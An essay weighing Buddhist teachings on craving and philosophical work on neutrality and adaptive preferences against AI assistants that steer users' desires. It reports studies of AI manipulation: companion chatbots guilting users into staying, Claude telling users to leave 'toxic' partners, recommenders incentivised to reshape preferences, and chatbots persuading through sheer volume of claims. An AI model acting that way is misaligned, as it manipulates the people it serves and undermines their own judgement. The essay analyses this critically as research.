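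The Buddha's advice to Dīghajāṇu, a layman who handled gold, is also practical. In Access to Insight's *Dighajanu (Vyagghapajja) Sutta*, the Buddha tells him to guard honest earnings against thieves, kings, fire, flood and "hateful heirs". He does not object to making money, but he compares wealth to a reservoir with four drains: sexual debauchery, drink, gambling and bad company.

In *Debtlessness*, the Buddha lists four kinds of happiness for the householder Anāthapiṇḍika, his most generous supporter: having honestly earned wealth, using it, owing nothing to anyone, and having done no wrong. He counts wealth as a source of happiness, though in the closing verse he says the first three kinds are not worth a sixteenth of the last.

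Lay people also have duties that tie them to particular others. In the *Sigalovada Sutta* (Access to Insight), a young man named Sigalaka worships the six directions every morning because his dying father told him to. The Buddha reinterprets the directions as parents, teachers, spouse and family, friends, workers, and holy men, and lists what a lay person and each of these groups owe each other. A husband, for instance, owes his wife faithfulness, gifts and a share of authority.

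These points matter little unless lay people can make some spiritual progress without first giving up their pleasures. In dhamma.gift's translation of the *Mahāvacchasutta*, the wanderer Vacchagotta asks whether any layman who still enjoys sensual pleasures has "gone beyond doubt". The Buddha says that far more than 500 have, and says the same of laywomen. According to a note, these people have reached the first or second of the four stages of awakening, and the third requires celibacy.

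The discourse only partly supports opponents of non-attachment. In it, people can enjoy themselves and still make progress, but the progress is towards the end of craving. Vacchagotta says that the Buddha's followers, including householders, incline towards Nibbāna as the Ganges inclines towards the sea, and he then asks to become a monk.

### When to teach about craving

The Buddha often taught about craving in stages, a method Buddhists call the gradual instruction. He spoke to a householder first about generosity, then about virtue and the heavens to which they lead. He then described the drawbacks of sensual pleasure and the rewards of renunciation. Thanissaro explains in *The Graduated Discourse* that the Buddha taught the four noble truths only when he saw that the listener was ready.

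This is a good precedent for not lecturing a woman about craving when she asks which phone to buy, but a poor one for neutrality. The Buddha had chosen the conclusion in advance, and he praised heaven before explaining what was wrong with its pleasures. His approach, like the promise to Nanda, also depends on a teacher who can tell what his listener is ready for, and the assistant would have to guess.

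Some householders wanted the harder teaching sooner. In Access to Insight's *Anathapindikovada Sutta*, Anāthapiṇḍika is dying in great pain, and the monk Sāriputta teaches him not to cling to his senses, his thoughts, this world or the next. Anāthapiṇḍika weeps. He says he isn't foundering, but he has never heard a talk like this in all his years of attending the Buddha. He learns that the monks do not give such talks to lay people, and he asks them to start, because some lay people have "little dust in their eyes" and are wasting away without them.

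A translator's note in dhamma.gift's *Majjhima Nikāya* defends the monks' practice on the grounds that a talk leading to complete detachment would not have been appropriate for lay people, who have families, possessions and occupations to look after. Anālayo (2010), in *Teachings to Lay Disciples*, doubts that there was any rule against giving lay people such talks. In a Chinese version, Sāriputta says only that he has not taught householders this way for a long time. Elsewhere in the Pali collection, a householder asks how to reach the final goal and learns eleven ways to reach it.

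Anāthapiṇḍika's complaint is fair whether or not the rule existed, because deciding that lay people are not suited to a teaching is itself paternalistic. The assistant should therefore explain non-attachment fully to anyone who asks, but its makers need not want everyone to ask.

### Neutrality between ideas of the good life

John Rawls gave the best-known secular argument for this kind of restraint in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Reasonable people in a free society disagree about what makes a life good, and he thought they would go on disagreeing. He concluded that a state should not base its constitution or basic laws on any one of their answers. A Buddhist who traces her suffering to craving and a sprinter who thinks the desire to win gives his life structure may well use the same chatbot. If the chatbot treats his desire as a problem, it favors her view on a question that he has good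 reason to think is his to decide.

But Rawls's argument was about states, which can fine and imprison people. A monastery or a meditation app is free to promote non-attachment. The argument applies more strongly to a system that people cannot easily avoid, such as an assistant built into their phones or one they must use to claim a benefit. It hardly applies to an AI coach that a smoker installs to help them quit.

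Some philosophers reject neutrality even for states. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so governments may encourage good ways of life. But he thought that many good lives are incompatible. A nun's life and a racing driver's might both be good, but one person can't lead both. Someone who accepts Raz's view could let an AI system discourage gambling addiction, but would still need a reason to prefer non-attachment to other good ways of life. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues avoid the problem by letting users decide what flourishing means.

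### Attachments worth having

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some attachments give people their reasons for living. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he called the commitments at the centre of a person's life "ground projects". They might include a piece of research, a political cause or bringing up a child. Someone who lost all of them might find no reason to go on living. Williams also discussed a man who can save either his wife or another person from drowning, but not both. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he stops to consider whether morality permits him to favour his wife.

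A discourse in the Udāna supports non-attachment. Visākhā, a laywoman, comes to the Buddha with wet hair and clothes because her grandchild has died. He asks whether she would like as many children and grandchildren as there are people in the city of Sāvatthī, and she says yes. He then asks how many people die there each day, and she admits that her hair would never be dry. He tells her that people with a hundred dear ones have a hundred sufferings, and people with none have none.

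Williams could accept the arithmetic and still reject the advice. Grief is part of loving someone in particular, and many people who have lost a grandchild would not choose to have loved the child less. Buddhists usually reply that non-attachment removes the clinging and leaves the love. But the love they describe in awakened people is impartial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equanimity makes it possible to extend lovingkindness, compassion and joy equally to all beings. A wife might reasonably want her husband to love her in a way he does not love everyone else.

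The advice to Sigalaka, to be loyal to his own parents and spouse, is closer to what she wants. A lay Buddhist can therefore keep most of what Williams valued. Users of a system that measured its success by how little they clung to anyone would have no guarantee of keeping it.

### Wanting less because one has less

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, without noticing that this is why. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he associates with Stoics and Buddhists, among others. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Adaptation tends to reverse when the option becomes available again, whereas someone who has learned by tasting the grapes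 that they dislike them will still dislike them when they are within reach.

The woman whose wish for gadgets fades during her chats with the assistant fits neither of Elster's descriptions neatly. She could afford the gadgets, so she isn't adapting to a lack of them. The assistant's makers planned the change in her, but she didn't. Her experience resembles the fox's change of mind because she doesn't know why her wish faded.

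The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to criticise anyone who measures welfare by how satisfied people are. People in lasting hardship often learn to expect little and be grateful for small mercies. One of his examples is a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 per cent of the widows. Widows were an especially deprived group in India, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had come to accept their condition.

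If developers train an AI system to reduce craving and score it by how little its users say they want, people like those widows will look like its greatest successes. The system could also raise its score by encouraging others to give up hope. A score that combined craving with health and income would be harder to raise this way, but the developers would have to decide how much weight to give each.

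### Mindfulness and protest

Ronald Purser, a professor of management and a Buddhist, argues in *McMindfulness* (2019) that employers who offer mindfulness courses leave the workload as it was and encourage workers to look for the causes of stress in their own minds. A calm worker may be less likely to ask for more staff.

There is little experimental evidence that meditation makes people put up with bad pay. In a series of experiments, Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs (2018) found that people who had just meditated were less motivated to do the tasks they were set, though they did them just as well. The sessions were short and the tasks were ordinary, so the findings don't show how meditators respond to bad pay.

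The charge of passivity is older than mindfulness courses. Keown, in *Buddhism and Contemporary Society* (2022), traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote in 1916 that Buddhist salvation was a purely personal achievement that no community could help with. Keown reports that many Buddhists reject such criticism, while others admit that it is partly true. Engaged Buddhists, who apply Buddhist ethics to social problems, have tried to correct this. The Vietnamese monk Thich Nhat Hanh, who coined the term "engaged Buddhism", trained young volunteers to rebuild bombed villages during the Vietnam War.

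They can also appeal to Buddhist doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists indifference among the three poisons and describes perseverance, a bodhisattva virtue, as putting energy into work that benefits oneself and others. Patient endurance, another of these virtues, includes not becoming angry when harmed by others. A person could have this virtue and still join a strike, though many strikers would say that anger led them to strike.

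B. R. Ambedkar is the hardest case for both sides. In 1956 he led hundreds of thousands of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, into Buddhism. He had long urged his followers to educate, agitate and organise, so his Buddhism was not passive. But he doubted that the Buddha had taught the four noble truths, because he thought they denied people hope. His example shows that Buddhists can be militant, but it gives little support to an AI system based on the second of those truths, that suffering comes from craving.

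### Influence without an aim

Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, and that the arrangement affects what people choose. Defenders of steering can apply this point here too, since even a plain comparison of five phones may make the woman want one of them more.

They are right about this, but the view that a system should not promote non-attachment requires only that its makers not set a target for how much users want. The system can still influence users. The assistant could tell her that her present phone will receive security updates for another two years. This is relevant to her question and may save her several hundred pounds, but it doesn't imply that liking phones is wrong.

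Opponents of making non-attachment a goal still need a way to choose among the influences an AI system can't avoid having on its users. "Help people with what they want" is a good start, but it is less helpful when the system's answer will itself affect what they want. In those cases, the system's makers have to rely on some view of what is good for users, even if it is only that they should be well informed and out of debt.

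### A founder and a care worker

Suppose the assistant has two more users. One has spent six years building a company that makes cheap hearing aids. She asks whether to put all £200,000 of her savings into the company to keep it going for another year. The other is a care worker who has found out that a new colleague earns £1.50 an hour more for the same job. He asks for help with a letter to his manager.

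An assistant that aims to reduce craving may ask the founder what success would change and suggest that she notice how attached she is to it. If she mostly wants people to admire her, this might do her good, because she may be relieved to see it and may keep her savings. But the company might be what Williams called a ground project, and people who can't afford other hearing aids have an interest in it too. The assistant can't tell which description fits her.

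The Buddha's advice to householders addresses her question without that guess. In a verse of Access to Insight's *Sigalovada Sutta*, he recommends dividing wealth into four parts: one to enjoy, two to invest in business and one to set aside against misfortune. That would put £100,000 into the company and keep £50,000 in reserve. The verse can't replace a financial adviser, but following it would limit her risk without trying to change her ambition.

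The care worker has more to lose. The assistant might tell him that comparing himself with his colleague is making him unhappy, which is probably true. By the end of the evening he feels calmer and decides not to send the letter. If he works 35 hours a week, that costs him £2,730 a year, which his employer keeps. If thousands of care workers get the same advice, it could hold down pay across the trade. His contentment is adaptive by Elster's test if he would want the higher rate again as soon as somebody offered it.

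When the user is a worker, the craving may be his employer's. In a note to his translation of the *Dighajanu (Vyagghapajja) Sutta* on Access to Insight, Narada Thera warns that wealth often multiplies desires, and that unrestrained craving causes resentment among underprivileged people who feel exploited by its effects. On this reading, the assistant would do better to talk to the employer. The Buddha told Sigalaka that employers owe their workers wages, food, care when they are sick and reasonable time off. He also said workers should be willing to start early and finish late when necessary, and an employer could easily quote that part alone.

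A better assistant would help the care worker write his letter, check that his pay is lawful and tell him how to find a union. If he says he lies awake resenting his colleague, it can offer to help with that too, and should tell him that he can sleep better and still ask for the money.

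## Does a good aim make preference shaping less manipulative?

Few people defend the ordinary social-media feed, which makes its users want things so that they will keep scrolling. The first real disagreement is over a feed that secretly ranks tempting posts lower to help its users. Defenders of steering regard this second feed as a remedy. People who would change desires only on request tend to think that it uses the same technique for a nicer purpose, and that both feeds are manipulative.

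### How engagement optimisation changes desires

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A system like this can change what someone wants in four steps.

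1. The system predicts how the user will react to each available post and puts the highest scorers at the top.
2. She reacts, sometimes from interest and sometimes from habit or irritation. The system records a click either way.
3. What she sees affects her. If she pauses over a picture of trainers, she gets more trainers, and after a few weeks she may want a pair and follow people who review them.
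4. The company retrains the system on her new behaviour, so its predictions now describe a person whom its earlier rankings helped to form.

Nobody has to intend the third step. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a diagram by Evans and Kasirzadeh to explain that whether the system gains from this step depends on what its makers reward. At time *x* the system observes the user's state, *s_x*, chooses posts, *a_x*, and receives a reward, *r_x*, such as a click. If it maximises only *r_x*, it gains nothing by changing her. If it maximises the sum of all its rewards, it has an incentive to make her easier to engage, because *a_x* affects her later states, which affect later rewards.

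In 2023 several large platforms seemed to be considering long-term measures of this kind, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that, ironically, a system with a longer horizon also has more room for slow manipulation, which is harder to detect. They add that a company can select for long-term influence even with a short-horizon system, if its engineers keep adjusting it and retain whichever version makes the most money.

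### Evidence from feeds, companion apps and chatbots

An incentive to change people doesn't show that anyone has changed. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets in random order. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Participants wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18), although they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets overall very slightly more (0.06).

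So clicks were a poor guide to what these people wanted to see about politics, but not a bad guide in general. The researchers looked at a single moment, so they could not observe desires changing. They also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation. Carroll and colleagues cite other studies in which changes to a recommender did affect users' moods, beliefs or preferences. The third step is plausible, but critics of feeds often overstate how well researchers have documented it.

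The evidence is clearer for companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps and then sent a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz.

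The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds when the bot simply said goodbye, and 98 seconds when it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity accounted for much of that effect, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each kind of manipulative reply, but enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that people continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

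The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, and De Freitas and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that a designer's aim affects how an app behaves. They may be right, but Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. With only one such app, we can't tell whether it behaved differently because its makers had good intentions or because they had no reason to keep people from leaving.

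General chatbots can end up making a person's judgements for her because she asks them to. In Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to make value judgements that were not her own or to act against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, and she accepted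 the verdict.

These figures mostly measure risk, since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that tuned an assistant on such ratings could teach it to take over people's judgement, even if the company's aim was good.

Sharma and colleagues think an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering her. They believe each person has to discover her values for herself. A defender of steering would reply that craving keeps people from discovering what they value.

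### Buddhist criticism of the attention economy

The attention economy is the business of capturing people's attention and selling it, usually to advertisers. Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, argues that it depends on "algorithmically reinforced craving" and on desire turnover, the rapid replacement of one want by the next. He thinks that people who can't direct their attention can't freely form intentions, and that without free intentions, choice is no longer distinct from compulsion.

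Manufacturers understood the commercial value of dissatisfaction long before online feeds existed. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, argued in an article called "Keep the Consumer Dissatisfied" that if everyone were satisfied, nobody would buy the new thing. On the Buddhist view, advertising that encourages dissatisfaction strengthens all three poisons. Better privacy law would not stop it, because firms are developing ways to target advertisements without collecting personal data, and those advertisements could create just as much craving.

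A feed that reduces craving conflicts with Hershock's recommendations, even if the creation of craving is what is wrong with an ordinary feed. He wants technology to support intelligent human practices instead of replacing them with "smart services", and to provide surroundings in which people cultivate their attention by their own effort. A feed that quietly guards a user's attention for her is a smart service, and it requires no effort from her.

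Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending*, a manifesto that Hershock and Hongladarom also signed, that attention always belongs to some moral outlook. They therefore think laws that only protect a person's right to direct her attention as she pleases do not go far enough. They ask how technology could help replace a "covert self-driven moral framework" with one directed at relieving suffering. This would change what people care about, for a good purpose. But they also ask how technology could make people more aware of the moral framework they already have, and secretly ranking content can't do that.

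A passage in the preprint *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending* (2024) is a useful warning against trusting Buddhist insight by itself. It discusses *The Attention Economy* (2001), a business book in which Thomas Davenport and John Beck told companies that they would get ahead by remembering that the human brain is mainly a "monkey mind", a Buddhist image for attention that jumps from one desire to another. Davenport and Beck recommended using this insight, which meditation teachers share, to sell.

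### Three accounts of manipulation

Whether the benevolent feed manipulates people depends partly on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. Carroll and colleagues review several definitions, most of which rely on one or more of three ideas.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The secret feed does this by showing the user fewer trainers without giving her a reason to want them less. But this account is too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet, yet many people would hesitate to call the photograph manipulative.

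Another account is that manipulation is hidden. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his colleagues think this separates it from persuasion and coercion, because nobody can consent to or resist an influence she doesn't know about. The secret feed is manipulative on this account too, but the companion apps fit it less well. A chatbot that announces it exists solely for you and begs you not to leave makes little effort to hide its influence, and some participants in the experiment told the bot that it was creepy. The philosopher Robert Noggle lists pressure as another way to understand manipulation, and pressure fits these replies better.

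The third idea is that manipulation exploits a weakness, which Susser and colleagues also include in their definition. A good aim has the best chance of making a difference on this account. An ordinary feed uses a gambler's weakness for betting to bring him back, while the benevolent feed uses its knowledge of the same weakness to protect him. But the benevolent feed also depends on another weakness, people's tendency not to scroll far or search for what they haven't been shown. The feed exploits that weakness if exploiting only means using a weakness to get a result, but not if it means turning the weakness against someone's interests.

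None of these accounts makes an exception for kind motives. Marcia Baron's view is stricter still, because she thinks a person can manipulate without being aware of intending to, if he intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how he does it.

### Scoring the feeds on four axes

Carroll and colleagues do not choose among the definitions. They propose four axes on which to assess an AI system.

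- *Incentives*: whether the system's training rewards it for changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Intent*: whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve an objective, as opposed to influencing people by accident.
- *Covertness*: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: whether people would have been better off without the influence.

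They introduced intent because they were studying manipulation that no designer had planned. The makers of the benevolent feed have the intent, whatever happens inside the system. Suppose they also keep adjusting the feed based on how much its users report wanting. The table compares this feed with an equally covert engagement feed and with a version its makers have announced.

| Axis | Secret feed tuned for engagement | Secret feed tuned to reduce craving | Announced feed tuned to reduce craving, with an off switch |
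|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change desires | Indirect, and only if later visits count | Direct | Direct |
| Intent to change desires | Often unclear | Clear, at least in the makers | Clear, at least in the makers |
| Covertness | High | High | Low, for users who understand the notice |
| Harm | Likely for some users | Probably less, but open to dispute | Probably less, and users who disagree can switch it off |

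A good aim makes preference shaping less harmful but no less covert, and it strengthens the incentive and the intent to change people's desires. A feed judged by how little people want succeeds only if it changes their desires, while an engagement feed can collect clicks without doing so. Telling people about the feed removes most of the covertness but doesn't change the incentives or intent. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded. They class influence that a person knows about and rejects as coercion, which is a good reason to include the off switch.

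The score for harm is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The benevolent feed compares well with an engagement feed, but perhaps not with a chronological one or with an evening away from the phone. Carroll and colleagues warn that the choice of comparison can hide a value judgement. And if the woman's later preferences determine whether she is better off, the feed is being judged by preferences it helped to shape. Formal models of changing rewards describe this problem more precisely.

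The same comparison works for the companion apps' farewells. Suppose a smoker with a strong urge is about to close the coach, the app he installed to help him quit, when it says it has one more thing to tell him. He stays out of curiosity, does a breathing exercise and doesn't smoke. The trick works on him exactly as it does on a lonely person trying to leave a companion app, and only the harm is different. He agreed to exercises, but not to this way of getting him to do them. The coach could instead remind him that he usually smokes at this hour and ask whether he wants to do the exercise first. Fewer smokers might stay, but the size of any difference is unknown because De Freitas and colleagues compared their hooks with a plain goodbye, not with an honest invitation.

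### Unavoidable influence and the user's check

Defenders of steering can repeat the cafeteria argument that influence is unavoidable and its direction is what matters. Carroll and colleagues give them a good example in a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what she believes, and would be useless without it. A definition of manipulation that included all intentional influence would also cover teaching.

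This answers anyone who objects to influence as such, but it does not justify secrecy. A feed must have some order, but its makers can still disclose how they chose it. The maths student knows that the program is meant to teach her maths. A defender might add that hardly anyone reads notices, so an announced feed would affect most people just as a secret one does, and that the people with the worst cravings would be the first to switch it off. He is probably right about the notices, which is a reason to write better ones. His second point is an argument for overriding people's wishes. It may be a good argument in some cases, but by making it he concedes that the feed is paternalistic.

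The critics' best reply is that secrecy keeps users from catching mistakes, however good the makers' intentions are. Suppose the feed misclassifies football posts as temptations to bet, and a man who coaches a children's team stops seeing his friends' match reports. He can work out what happened and complain if he knows about the ranking, but otherwise he will think his friends have stopped posting. The makers may also misread complaints that the feed is dull as signs of success, since that is roughly the effect they wanted. A company that earns its money from engagement at least loses revenue when bored users leave.

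The makers also cannot treat approval or continued use as evidence of consent. Claude's users were more likely to approve of conversations that put their own judgement at risk, and the people the chatbot kept talking when they tried to say goodbye did not enjoy staying.

A system built with good intentions can also pass to an owner who doesn't share them. To protect its users, the benevolent feed has to estimate how strongly each post will tempt each of them, and an advertiser would pay a great deal for those estimates. A new owner could move the most tempting posts to the top by reversing the sign of one number in the ranking formula. Users who had never heard of the ranking would have no way of noticing the change.

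### When the system argues better than the user

The critics assume that a person who knows what a system is trying to do can judge its influence for herself. This assumption is fairly safe for a feed with an off switch, but less safe for the chatbot that asks a woman what she hopes a new phone will change, because the chatbot works through conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something neutral did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the last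 experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers who had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

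A good aim gives little protection here, because the truth of the claims hardly mattered. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader, human or AI, had made things up (correlation 0.05). An assistant with a mistaken idea of what is good for the woman could therefore persuade her about as well as one with a correct idea. Telling her that she is talking to an AI may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although this differs from disclosing the AI's aim.

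These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Opinions about British policy may also be easier to change than a liking for gadgets. But the assistant talks to the woman every few days for months, rather than once for fifteen minutes, and can renew the effect each time. The experiments did not test repeated conversations like these.

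If the AI system's makers want the user to be able to weigh what it tells her, they could have it make one point at a time and wait for her answer. That would make it only as persuasive as a well-coached debater, which is still more persuasive than most people expect when they ask about a phone.

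## Whose judgement counts, before the change or after it?

Suppose the assistant's makers interview the woman whose wish for new gadgets has faded. Six months ago she would have refused any attempt to change what she wanted, but now she says she is glad of the change. Defenders of steering would go by what she says now, because they think craving clouded her earlier judgement. People who would change desires only on request would go by what she would have said at the start. Designers have to take a side, because a system that learns from its users' approval has to take that approval from some point in time.

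### A model in which values can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) sets out the options formally. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function is fixed, so the model can't represent a person whose preferences change.

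A dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state". Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change that state as well as the world. An action can therefore score well by the person's current values and badly by her later ones. Carroll and colleagues let θ cover moods, beliefs and urges as well as considered preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them. If no policy is best by all the values a person could have, they call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which values count.

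Two of their definitions matter most here.

- **Influence.** Imagine a system that always does nothing. The person's values would still develop in some way, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the different courses her values might take. This definition covers teaching and accidents as well as manipulation.
- **Unambiguous desirability.** Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total score of policy π by the values θ, and π_noop for the policy of doing nothing. Then π is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach. In other words, every version of her that could come about would think the system at least as good as no system.

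### Ten days of a craving exercise

Suppose a chatbot has ten days in which it can send a smoker a daily exercise that weakens his craving. He likes smoking and finds the exercise tiresome, so by his present values each day of exercise scores −4. Suppose also that one day of exercise changes his values, though real exercises work more slowly. By his new values, each day of exercise scores +3. A day without exercise scores 0 by either set of values and lets the craving return.

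Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system. The table shows what the chatbot would do under each.

| Objective | Values that score each day | Score for ten days of exercises | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has on that day | −4 + (9 × 3) = 23 | Trains him |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | 10 × 3 = 30 | Trains him |
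| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | 10 × −4 = −40 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had on that day without the chatbot | 10 × −4 = −40 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has on that day, but the chatbot may not influence them | Ruled out | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has on that day, with no thought for later days | −4 on day one | Nothing |
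| Privileged reward | Those the designer thinks correct | 30 or −40 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with doing nothing | −40 and 30 | Nothing |

Under ParetoUD, the chatbot considers only unambiguously desirable policies. Among those, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. Here the smoker's present values rule out every policy that includes the exercise, so only doing nothing is left.

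Under real-time reward, the total is −4 after one day, −1 after two and 2 after three, so the training is worthwhile from day three. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for cases in which a person's values can change once and never change back. If life after the change can score better on average than the best life without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. They think recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) come closest to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wanted at that moment.

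A chatbot that planned only two days ahead would leave the smoker alone. But planning only a short way ahead encourages clickbait, and a system can plan further ahead than it seems to. In 2016 YouTube picked each video by how much it would add to the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining a recommender like this on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as one built to plan ahead.

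The chatbot has the most freedom under final reward. Even with only one day, it would train the smoker, because that day would score +3 under his new values. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is a little like this, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Initial reward protects the smoker's present view, but it would protect a bad habit just as firmly. If he had started with the new values, the chatbot would send him the exercise every day, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway. If the smoker would have adopted the new values by day six without help, the chatbot would start the exercises on day six.

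Adding up scores from different days, as real-time reward does, also assumes that a person uses the same scale before and after the change. Suppose the smoker had guessed that his later scores would outweigh his earlier one, and had reported −40 when he meant −4. The total would be −13, and the chatbot would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

They also give an example in which real-time reward leads to a change that nobody wants. A man currently scores a day when the system leaves him alone at 5 and a day when it acts on him at 0. After the change he is easier to please, and he scores the same days at 25 and 20. He prefers to be left alone both before and after the change, yet over ten days the system can collect 185 by changing him and only 50 by leaving him as he is. Developers who reward a system for keeping users content could get this result without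 intending it.

### The same numbers for addictive clips

The table would be the same if the exercise were replaced with a stream of short videos. The first day of videos annoys the user and scores −4. Once she is hooked, each day of them scores +3, while a day without them scores 0 and lets the habit fade. A chatbot that trains the smoker would therefore also hook her, and one that leaves her alone would also leave him smoking, because the model represents freeing someone and hooking someone in the same way.

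Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. In their examples, a feed can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. Each influence scores −100 by the person's original values and +100 by the later ones, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would judge Bob's case by his original values and Diana's by her later ones, but no single objective based only on these scores can give both answers.

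One reply is that the numbers omit important facts, such as whether Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such gaps, but doubt that designers could ever fill them all. They also say the model expresses meta-preferences only indirectly, because it scores what happens to a person and has no separate score for how her values change. That separate score seems to be the main thing missing from the smoker's case. His −4 might mean that he wants to go on craving cigarettes, or only that he finds breathing exercises boring.

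### When both sets of values agree

Suppose instead that the smoker wants to lose his craving, and so scores each day of the exercise at +1. Ten days are now worth 10 by his present values and 30 by his later ones, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The influence is unambiguously desirable, and the chatbot trains him under seven of the eight objectives. Only constrained real-time reward prevents this, because it rules out changing his values even when he wants them changed. It would allow the exercise only on the tenth day, when no days remain on which his values could be different.

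This test looks like a formal version of the request rule, with approval afterwards added to consent beforehand, but it doesn't require a request. If the woman had enjoyed the clips from the start, at +1 a day, her totals would also be 10 and 30, and hooking her would be unambiguously desirable under this test. Many people enjoy their first cigarettes too. A designer who used the test would have to ask people to score the change itself, not just their first experience of it.

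The test can also be too strict. Suppose the smoker might relapse and come to resent the exercise because it reminded him that he had failed. The exercise scores −2 a day by those values, or −20 over the ten days, so it is no longer unambiguously desirable. The definition counts every set of values he could reach under any policy, however unlikely, so help that he wants now and would be glad of later can fail the test because of resentment he may never feel. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings only doing nothing would pass. They suggest that designers in that position should ask whether to build the system at all.

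### Parfit's poet and Paul's vampires

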